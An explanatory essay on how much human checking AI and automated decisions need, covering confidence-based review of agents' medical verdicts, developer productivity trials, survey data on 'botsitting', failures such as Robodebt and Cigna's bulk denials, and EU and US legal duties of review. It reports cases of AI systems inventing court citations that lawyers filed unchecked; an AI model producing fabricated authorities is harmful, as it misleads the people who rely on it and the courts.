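An organisation that reviews finished work can limit its review to the results an agent is unsure about. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much review this would take for 16 agents. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, gave each agent 750 questions about medical records, such as whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The system accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician.

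If the system accepts a share s of the verdicts without review, a share a of those is correct, and the clinician gets a share r of the others right, the overall reliability is

sa + (1 − s)r

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that r was 90 per cent and did not measure it. They used half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review while keeping reliability at 81 per cent or higher. They then used the other half to test whether they could be 95 per cent confident that reliability was at least 76 per cent. They set the requirement higher in the first half to leave a margin for error.

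The table gives results for five agents. The figures for verdicts accepted without review follow from the formula.

| Agent | Correct with no review | Sent for review | Correct among those accepted | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 82% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% | 82.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 76% | 80.9% |
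| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 83% | 87.4% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review to reach the same target of 81 per cent. This is because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If cases were picked for review at random, either agent would need nearly half of its cases reviewed to reach that target. Picking them by stated confidence instead saves about 19 reviews in every 100 cases for Sonnet 5 and about 9 for GPT-5.4.

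Results at a single target can mislead, because some agents use only a few levels of confidence, so the review threshold can be set at only a few points. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranks its own answers better than MiniMax-M3 does, but it needs far more review in the table because its nearest usable threshold overshoots the target by 11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and met the requirement only when every case went to a clinician. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2 per cent overall with only 11 per cent of cases sent for review, but that score was too close to the target for the researchers to be confident that it had passed.

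The assumption that clinicians are right 90 per cent of the time also limits what any agent can achieve. A target of 85 per cent, plus the five-point margin, requires the same accuracy as the clinicians', so every agent has to send more than 90 per cent of its cases for review. That assumption may be optimistic, since the cases that make an agent unsure are probably harder for people too. If clinicians got only 75 per cent of the reviewed cases right, Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76 per cent target with the same threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not.

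## Time spent checking AI output at work

Chatrath and colleagues counted how many verdicts a clinician would have to review, but a manager also needs to know how long the reviews take. An AI that drafts a letter in seconds saves no time if checking the letter takes as long as writing it would have.

The net gain from using AI is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent making sure it can be trusted, as the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). Some published estimates include only the time saved on the draft. Anthropic estimated that Claude often cuts legal and managerial tasks from over an hour to a few minutes. But those estimates leave out the time people spend checking or refining the output, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity,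 Anthropic Says*. If a 60-minute task shrinks to 5 minutes but checking takes another 25, the estimated saving would be 55 minutes and the actual saving 30.

### Measured time: the METR trials

The best-known measurement comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026).

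Screen recordings show that the developers spent about 9 per cent of their time on the AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, so this work accounted for about 11 minutes. Even if it had taken no time, the task would still have taken about 108. Checking was therefore a large part of the slowdown but probably not all of it. Frey also blames prompting and waiting.

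The developers thought that AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent, when it had actually increased it by nearly 20 per cent. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, could complete about half of the test tasks that took skilled people an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete about half of those that took them about 12 hours.

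METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Returning developers were about 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, warns against quoting the 18 per cent as a finding. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the trial probably lost some of the people and tasks that benefited most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say how much more.

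Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made the time they recorded for each task unreliable. A developer who supervises four agents for an hour may log four hours of task time but has worked only one. Researchers will probably have to track how developers spend the whole day instead of timing each task.

### What Anthropic measured among its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose staff use AI agents far more than most. It reports growth in "meta-work", roughly the work of managing those agents. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a summary on a Chinese financial news site, meta-work rose from about 10 per cent of employees' interactive sessions with Claude in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent by spring 2026. Hochstein's blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) treats the figure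 as an estimate of time and reports the highest share, 29 per cent, among infrastructure staff.

But the measure counts chats, not hours. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary that covers the methods, says that an automated classifier used one-line summaries of 2,000 chats to label each as meta-work or not. Meta-work includes planning and reviewing for other agents, writing reusable instructions for Claude, building dashboards to monitor agents, and documenting ways of working. It doesn't include time an engineer spends reading an agent's code in an editor. The share of time that staff spend checking could therefore be well above or well below 22 per cent.

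The rise from 10 to 22 per cent is unlikely to be chance, because it would be more than three standard errors even with only 200 summaries from each period. It is harder to know how well a program can classify a chat from a single line.

A rising share would not show that people were wasting more time, even if it did measure hours. When AI makes the rest of a job faster, checking takes up more of what is left. Here is an invented example:

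| | Producing the work | Checking it | Total | Share spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 14% |
| With AI, same check | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 67% |
| With AI, longer check | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 86% |

The last row has by far the highest share of checking and still takes half as long as working by hand.

Anthropic found that the share of outside users' coding sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months. The agents may have made fewer mistakes, or people may have given them more work of other kinds.

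### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything that their agents produce in a week. They assumed 0.75 words per token (the unit of text that a language model produces) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
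|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours, so engineers cannot check everything by reading it. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would cover about 2 per cent. These figures are calculated from the volume of text, and nobody timed the employees. Much of the text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to see, so the true burden would be smaller. On the other hand, the calculation assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is comfortable for a novel but much too fast for finding a fault in code or a contract.

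So the engineers must already be checking selectively, even if no one has chosen a rule for what to check. The agents make this difficult. One engineer complained that they ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone, so the engineer can't tell which request to read first.

### Review queues

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agent spent about 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Anthropic's interactive sessions waiting for a person. Some of those waits end with an approval and others with a new instruction, so the figure measures delay, not checking. If people had always responded at once, the sessions would have finished in a fifth of the time. Whether that matters depends on the work. Hochstein points out that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and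 an idle agent costs much less than an idle engineer.

Delay can grow much faster than the hours spent on review. Suppose a team can review ten code changes a day, and that changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. In the simplest queueing model, the average change then spends 1/(10 − λ) working days in the queue and under review, where λ is the number that arrive each day. That is half a day with eight arrivals a day, a full day with nine, and two days with nine and a half. Going from eight arrivals to nine adds only an eighth to the reviewers' workload but doubles the delay. A survey of reviewers' hours would show only that small increase in workload, even though the people waiting for approval would certainly notice the longer wait.

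If a team can review ten changes a day, its backlog grows without limit when more than ten arrive each day. At Anthropic, the number of commits (saved changes to code) per engineer rose to 5.1 times its December 2025 level. After a similar rise, a team that had received eight changes a day would receive about 40, and its backlog would grow by 30 a day. The team would have to hire reviewers, review less carefully, let some changes through unread, or have agents review each other's work, as some Anthropic employees do.

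Lighter review does not seem to have let many obvious faults into the code. The report compares agent-written and hand-written code by the same person in the same month and directory. Engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates over 90 days, which suggests that the accepted code was about as good as before. But the comparison covers only code that engineers had already accepted, so it cannot show how many faults they caught first. Engineers are also unlikely to delete faulty code that nobody has looked at. The report itself cautions, "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026).

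### What office workers and accountants report

The most widely quoted survey figure is the 6.4 hours a week that workers said they spent "botsitting", from Glean's press release *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026). Glean sells AI software to companies. In December 2025 and January 2026, its Work AI Institute surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, with 3,000 in the US and 1,500 each in the UK and Australia. They also said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week.

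Botsitting includes checking, but also covers other work. Its activities are giving the AI background information, supervising its output, debugging its errors, cleaning up AI-generated work and switching between tools. The release does not divide the hours among these activities. If each took the same time, supervising, debugging and cleaning up would take about 3.8 hours. People might spend some of that time anyway, since a person who asks for a summary has to read it to use it.

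Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* argues that more than half of the time saved comes back as other work, and the 6.4 hours of botsitting are 58 per cent of the 11 hours reported as saved. But subtracting the botsitting from the savings is valid only if people left it out when they estimated those savings. Someone who says AI saves them two hours on a report may already have allowed for the half-hour they spend correcting it. If most people answered this way, the 11 hours are already a net figure, and subtracting the 6.4 would count the botsitting twice. The release doesn't give the wording of either question, so it is impossible to tell whether they did.

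Glean also has an interest in the answer, because its product connects AI to a company's own data and it blames much of the lost time, in its release, on AI that lacks such context. This interest may have influenced what the survey counted as lost time, though it doesn't make the hours wrong. The bigger concern is that both figures are people's own estimates, and the METR developers could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

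The same survey also contains evidence of too little checking. Sixty-nine per cent of AI users admitted to passing on AI-generated work they had not verified, did not fully understand or could not confidently stand behind. Forty-one per cent sometimes delivered work they could not have explained if asked. Not all of this is careless, because some AI-written work, such as a lunch invitation, hardly needs verifying. Still, a company's staff could easily spend hours checking harmless drafts while sending out important ones unread.

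Accountants have similar complaints. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that checking is reducing what their profession gains from AI. In October, *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) described a report from Datarails, which sells software to finance departments. Datarails found that checking AI was taking up more of finance teams' time, and that the vast majority of chief financial officers did not trust AI to produce material ready for the board. Distrust may explain some of the extra checking, because a finance chief who distrusts the software will have staff check more of its output, however often it is right.

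### Costs passed to the recipient

People who use AI can also save time by leaving the checking to somebody else. *AI Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes the result as a debt that often falls on someone other than the person who incurred it. Judges, teachers, clients and colleagues have to correct or reject work that the sender never verified. The paper doesn't measure how much time this takes.

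Frey gives the example of an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. The motion contained fabricated citations and other errors from an AI. The firm's review missed them, but the opposing lawyers found them. A survey of the firm's staff would have counted the time they saved on the draft but not the time the opposing lawyers spent checking it.

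Unchecked AI output can look efficient even when it wastes time overall. Suppose an employee could check an AI-written memo in 15 minutes but instead sends it unchecked to ten colleagues. If each loses four minutes to its mistakes, the employee has saved 15 minutes but the colleagues have lost 40 in total. They may also repeat one another's checks, because none of them knows what the others have looked up. *AI Debt* therefore argues for measuring time across the whole workflow, and for controls such as automated tests of citations before a document goes out. Those tests would quickly catch an invented case but would miss a real one that the writer had misread.

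### When checking time is wasted

Under the break-even rule, an hour of checking is wasted only if the errors it catches would have cost less than the hour. Glean's 6.4 hours a week would cost $320 for an employee who costs $50 an hour. If all that time went to checking and prevented one mistaken $500 payment a week, it would save more than it cost. If it prevented nothing, even one hour would be too much, unless the office needed the checks to measure its error rate. Survey data on hours alone cannot show which case applies.

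The comparison should also include the checking that people did before AI, such as managers reading their junior staff's drafts. If a lawyer used to spend two hours a week on this and now spends three reading an AI's drafts instead, AI has added only one hour of checking.

An office could get much better evidence from a simple log. For a few weeks, each reviewer would record how long each check took, whether they changed anything and whether the change mattered. If 200 checks take six minutes each and find four errors that matter, the office has spent 20 hours, or $1,000 at $50 an hour, which is $250 per error. It can compare that with what such errors usually cost, and see which kinds of output contained them. Somebody else should recheck a random part of the log for errors the reviewers missed and correct output they wrongly changed.

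## Cases of harm from thin review, and legal duties to review

An organisation that hardly checks its decisions has no log from which to compare what checks cost with what they catch, and it may learn how much harm its errors do only when something goes badly wrong. Four well-documented cases, involving a ship, a welfare agency, an insurer and lawyers, show which check would have caught the error and roughly what that check would have cost.

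### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the damage at about $2 million and the lost revenue at about $5 million.

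About an hour after the ship left port, a cable had come loose from its GPS antenna. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second, then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. None of the officers noticed for about 34 hours.

They checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a chart. But they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that fed the autopilot, so the chart would have matched the autopilot's display however wrong both were. The autopilot also had an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS was using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and compass data, the two positions could hardly disagree.

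The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from the signals of radio stations on land. It showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had failed earlier. Two officers said they had occasionally compared its position with the GPS position, but the Board concluded that nobody had been doing so deliberately.

The ship drifted off course by an average of half a mile an hour. The two receivers normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda and by much less near the US coast, so one comparison in each four-hour watch would probably have revealed the fault on the first day. Nine two-minute comparisons would cost $18 a voyage at an invented rate of $60 an hour, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented one such accident in about 390,000 voyages.

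The officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. On the last evening, lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer did nothing. He also told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not, because the GPS showed the ship on track. This looks like automation bias, though the false report also deprived the captain of a chance to catch the error. A depth alarm could have given perhaps 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it on the setting used in port.

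### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax office records and divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income, or repay the difference in benefits.

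Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Their average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight on benefits. An expert who reported to the later inquiry points out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

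By late 2016 the robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

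The flaw was systematic, so a small sample would have exposed it. If an official needed an hour to compare each debt with the person's payslips, at a hypothetical A$60 an hour, checking 300 random cases would cost A$18,000. Even if only 5 per cent of the debts were wrong, the sample would contain about 15 wrong debts.

Checking every debt this way would also have been worthwhile. The debts averaged about A$4,300 a person, so if wrongly charging someone does at least that much harm, a check costing A$60 is justified once 1.4 per cent of debts are wrong. Checking 20,000 notices a week would have taken about 500 full-time staff.

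Both calculations require the payslips. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office examined the debts and was satisfied that they were accurate, based on the tax data the department held. That test had the same defect as the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty, because it used the data that had produced the error. The department had paused the scheme in January 2017, but resumed it after the Ombudsman cleared it in April and ran it until 2019.

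Better sampling might not have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. Lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The government cancelled the debts after a court challenge, but an honest answer to the Ombudsman could have ended the scheme more than two years earlier.

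### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covered the test being claimed. Former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

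Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical refusal, which a nurse and a doctor both review, can cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about the same, so Cigna had been paying for them without review, which is roughly consistent with the break-even rule. PxDx let Cigna refuse those claims without review. Patients and their doctors then bore the cost of unchecked mistakes. For one nerve test, Cigna expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

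Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that PxDx only matches codes and is not AI, that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. It added that most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for a refused test. In a longer statement, Cigna Healthcare said that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, and that a doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* adds that many insurers, including Medicare, have similar rules about which diagnoses justify a test.

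These are reasonable points about how much harm each mistake does, but they don't establish how many of the 300,000 refusals were mistaken. Cigna could have estimated the error rate to within about 5 percentage points by having doctors read a random 400 of them in full. At $300 each, this would have cost $120,000, or 40 cents for every refusal.

Appeals are a poor substitute for such a sample, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

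Several patients sued, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true, and on that assumption found that doctors could not oversee the software in 1.2 seconds per claim. The judge also found that three of the six patients' claims had not been refused through PxDx. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a timetable for arguing class-action status that runs until March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law.

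### Court filings with invented citations

In June 2023 a New York judge penalised lawyers whose brief relied on court decisions that an AI had made up. The case, Mata v. Avianca, was the first prominent one of its kind. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), there were 1,058 such cases in the US by June 2026, about 40 per cent of them caused by lawyers and the rest by people representing themselves. Cronkite News (2025) reported that a judge found 12 of the 19 cases cited in one Arizona brief to be "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported".

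Checking that a case exists takes perhaps two minutes, which costs $10 for a lawyer at $300 an hour. Checking all 19 citations would cost $190. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists a lawyer who had to pay $2,500 after failing to verify an AI's citations. If every invented citation led to a penalty of that size, checking every citation would save money when more than 0.4 per cent were invented. If courts caught only one in five, the threshold would be 2 per cent. UNC Law Library cites a study in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Those rates are for answers rather than citations, but they suggest that the share of invented citations is often above both thresholds.

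A lawyer cannot safely check only a sample of citations. A random sample of three of the 19 citations in the Arizona brief would have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one bad one. But if only one of the 19 had been bad, a sample of that size would have missed it 84 per cent of the time.

A real case can also fail to support the argument, and the lawyer has to read it to find out. At 20 minutes a case, reading all 19 would take more than six hours and cost $1,900. That expense is harder to justify if the only benefit is avoiding the penalty, but losing the client's case may cost far more.

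A lawyer who skips these checks also makes work for others. The judge in Mata attached one of the invented decisions to the ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, at first included that decision's full text, with links to other invented cases. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

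### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

To calculate the error rate of unchecked decisions, you need to know how many there were as well as how many went wrong. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have written with AI and not checked. If 1,000 reported filings with invented citations came from 100,000 unchecked ones, the rate is 1 per cent. If they came from 10 million, it is 0.01 per cent.

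Charlotin's count also leaves out fake citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, because, with a few exceptions, it includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives the database's worldwide total as 712 in December 2025, and Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, gives it as 2,184 in October 2026. The total may have tripled because more people use AI, because they check less, or because judges have learned what to look for.

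This selection of cases can mislead in both directions. Investigators did not write reports on voyages where officers ignored the Loran-C and still reached Boston safely, so a collection of accidents makes skipping a check look more dangerous than it usually is. It also leaves out errors that nobody discovers, which makes unchecked work look safer than it is. Needless checks are underrepresented too, because hardly anybody investigates one that delayed a payment by a week.

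Cases like these can still show how a check fails. A single grounding is enough to show that an hourly check can be worthless if it uses the same data as the system it checks. To estimate how often lawyers cite invented cases, a researcher would have to look up every citation in a random sample of filings.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The law sometimes requires a review regardless of the error rate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 25, 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

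An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In many cases, therefore, Article 22 guarantees a review only to people who ask for one.

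An organisation cannot avoid the article just by having a person sign automated decisions. Europe's data protection authorities say in guidelines from 2018 that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening a file would clearly fail this test, although it is less clear that refusing to pay for a $350 blood test has a "similarly significant" effect.

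In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the agency could have said that it only calculated a number, and the lender could have said that a member of staff made the decision.

The UK loosened its version in February 2026. Organisations there can now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people and offer human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

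### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Unlike Article 22, which protects the person affected by a decision, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how companies design AI systems. They must design "high-risk" systems, which include many that decide on jobs, credit or welfare benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In particular, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

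Neither article requires a person to check every output. The amount of oversight should match the risk, so a company could presumably check only a sample or selected outputs if it could show that this was effective. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how to meet the duty or who the overseer should be.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

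Two officers who compare the same two faces can make the same mistake, because some strangers look so alike that anyone would take them for the same person. Information from outside the photographs, such as proof that the person was elsewhere, would help more than a third officer.

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to most high-risk uses, including the benefits systems and biometric identification described above, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

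Even then, it would probably not cover a system like Robodebt. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. The Act would probably not cover PxDx either, if it works as Cigna says. Article 22 applies to automated decisions of any kind that use personal data, including those made by this kind of software.

### Is a person owed an individual review?

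The break-even rule weighs the harm of a wrongful refusal against the expense of preventing it. Many lawyers and philosophers object that someone who loses a benefit by mistake has been wronged, and that larger savings on other people's cases do not justify this. They also think that person is entitled to have somebody consider their circumstances and listen to their side. A person may reasonably want this even if it makes the decision no more accurate.

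A right to review also has a practical justification, because an organisation's break-even calculation may leave out losses that fall on other people. The right protects those people whatever the result of the calculation.

US constitutional law takes a middle position. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could cut off someone's welfare payments. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), it held that the procedure a person is owed depends on three things: what they stand to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what that safeguard would cost the government. This test is close to the break-even rule, except that it must count the person's own loss.

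The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to deciding how accurate a procedure should be by simply weighing costs and benefits, but he also denied that people have a right to the most accurate procedure possible, since no society could afford it. He argued that they have a right to procedures that give proper weight to the injustice of a mistake, and the same weight for everyone. This seems more workable than a right to full review of every decision. It would rule out Cigna's choice to refuse claims unread if the company gave no weight to the patients it wrongly refused, but it would allow a tax office to send out small refunds without anyone reading the file.

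A right to a human reviewer can also conflict with a right to an accurate decision. If reviewers overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones, they leave people as a group worse off. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might sometimes serve people better. That would not satisfy someone who wants a hearing, but they could ask for one after the machine had decided.

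### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence mostly contradicts.

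If that is right, the rules can do harm. A government can defend a faulty system by saying that a human makes the final decision, and the public may accept a system it would otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the output gets the blame, while those who bought or designed the system escape it. ProPublica's sources said the doctor's signature at Cigna did little except make the refusal look like a medical decision.

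Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that any human oversight they propose works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before it took effect.

One reply is that people catch errors quite well under some conditions. In the German breast screening study, warnings that appeared only after a radiologist had passed a scan led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could use such evidence. The reply is therefore an objection only to abandoning human review everywhere.

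More seriously, institutions can fail as badly as individual reviewers. Cabinet approved Robodebt, and an Ombudsman's investigation failed to stop it, because officials withheld what they knew from both. Public review would have helped only if the public had learned about the income averaging. But a claimant with payslips could show that a debt was wrong without anyone's cooperation, as long as somebody was obliged to look at the payslips.

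Dropping the duty of human review before anything better exists would also be risky, because an agency could save the reviewers' wages and put nothing in their place. A government could require both a test of the whole system and a person who can correct a single case.

### Review on request, of refusals only, or of everything

A law that gives people a right to review must also settle who gets a review. Suppose an agency's software makes 100,000 decisions. It refuses 20,000 applications, 2,000 of them wrongly, and approves 80,000, of which 1,600 should have been refused. Reviewers correct 80 per cent of the errors they see and never overturn a correct decision. If people have to ask for a review, 5 per cent of those refused do so, and those wrongly refused are about twice as likely to ask as the others. All these figures are invented except the 5 per cent, which is the share Cigna expected.

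| Who gets a review | Reviews | Wrongful refusals corrected | Wrongful approvals corrected | Reviews per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 1,000 | 160 | 0 | 6 |
| Everyone refused | 20,000 | 1,600 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 35 |

Review on request takes the least work per error corrected, because people who ask for it are more likely to have been wrongly refused. But it leaves 1,840 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals in place. Those who don't ask may be ill, unable to find their records or unaware that software made the decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that departments tell people in plain language when they use automated decisions, and give them a clear way to seek review.

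One successful appeal does not help the next person unless somebody corrects the rule. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), a law article, asks how an individual review would lead to that correction. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to tell senior officials about tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, and that body could find errors that nobody had appealed.

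California already requires review of health insurance refusals. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may refuse or reduce requested care as not medically necessary. Insurers can approve requests automatically, so the law concentrates reviewers' time on the decisions that hurt patients. The Cigna lawsuit shows that the law also needs a way to check that reviewers examine requests before signing refusals.

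Reviewing only refusals makes less sense when an approval can do harm. A wrongly approved driving licence endangers other people. A welfare overpayment can turn into a debt years later, even if it seems to favour the recipient at first.

In the example, reviewing approvals as well as refusals takes 80,000 more reviews and corrects 1,280 more errors, or one for every 62.5 extra reviews. Reviewers would probably correct fewer than this, because the share of wrong decisions they saw would fall from 10 to 3.6 per cent, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer. If approvals seldom do serious harm, the agency could review every refusal and a random 1,000 approvals. Reviewers would correct only about 16 wrongful approvals in the sample, but the agency could use it to check whether the error rate among approvals was still near 2 per cent.
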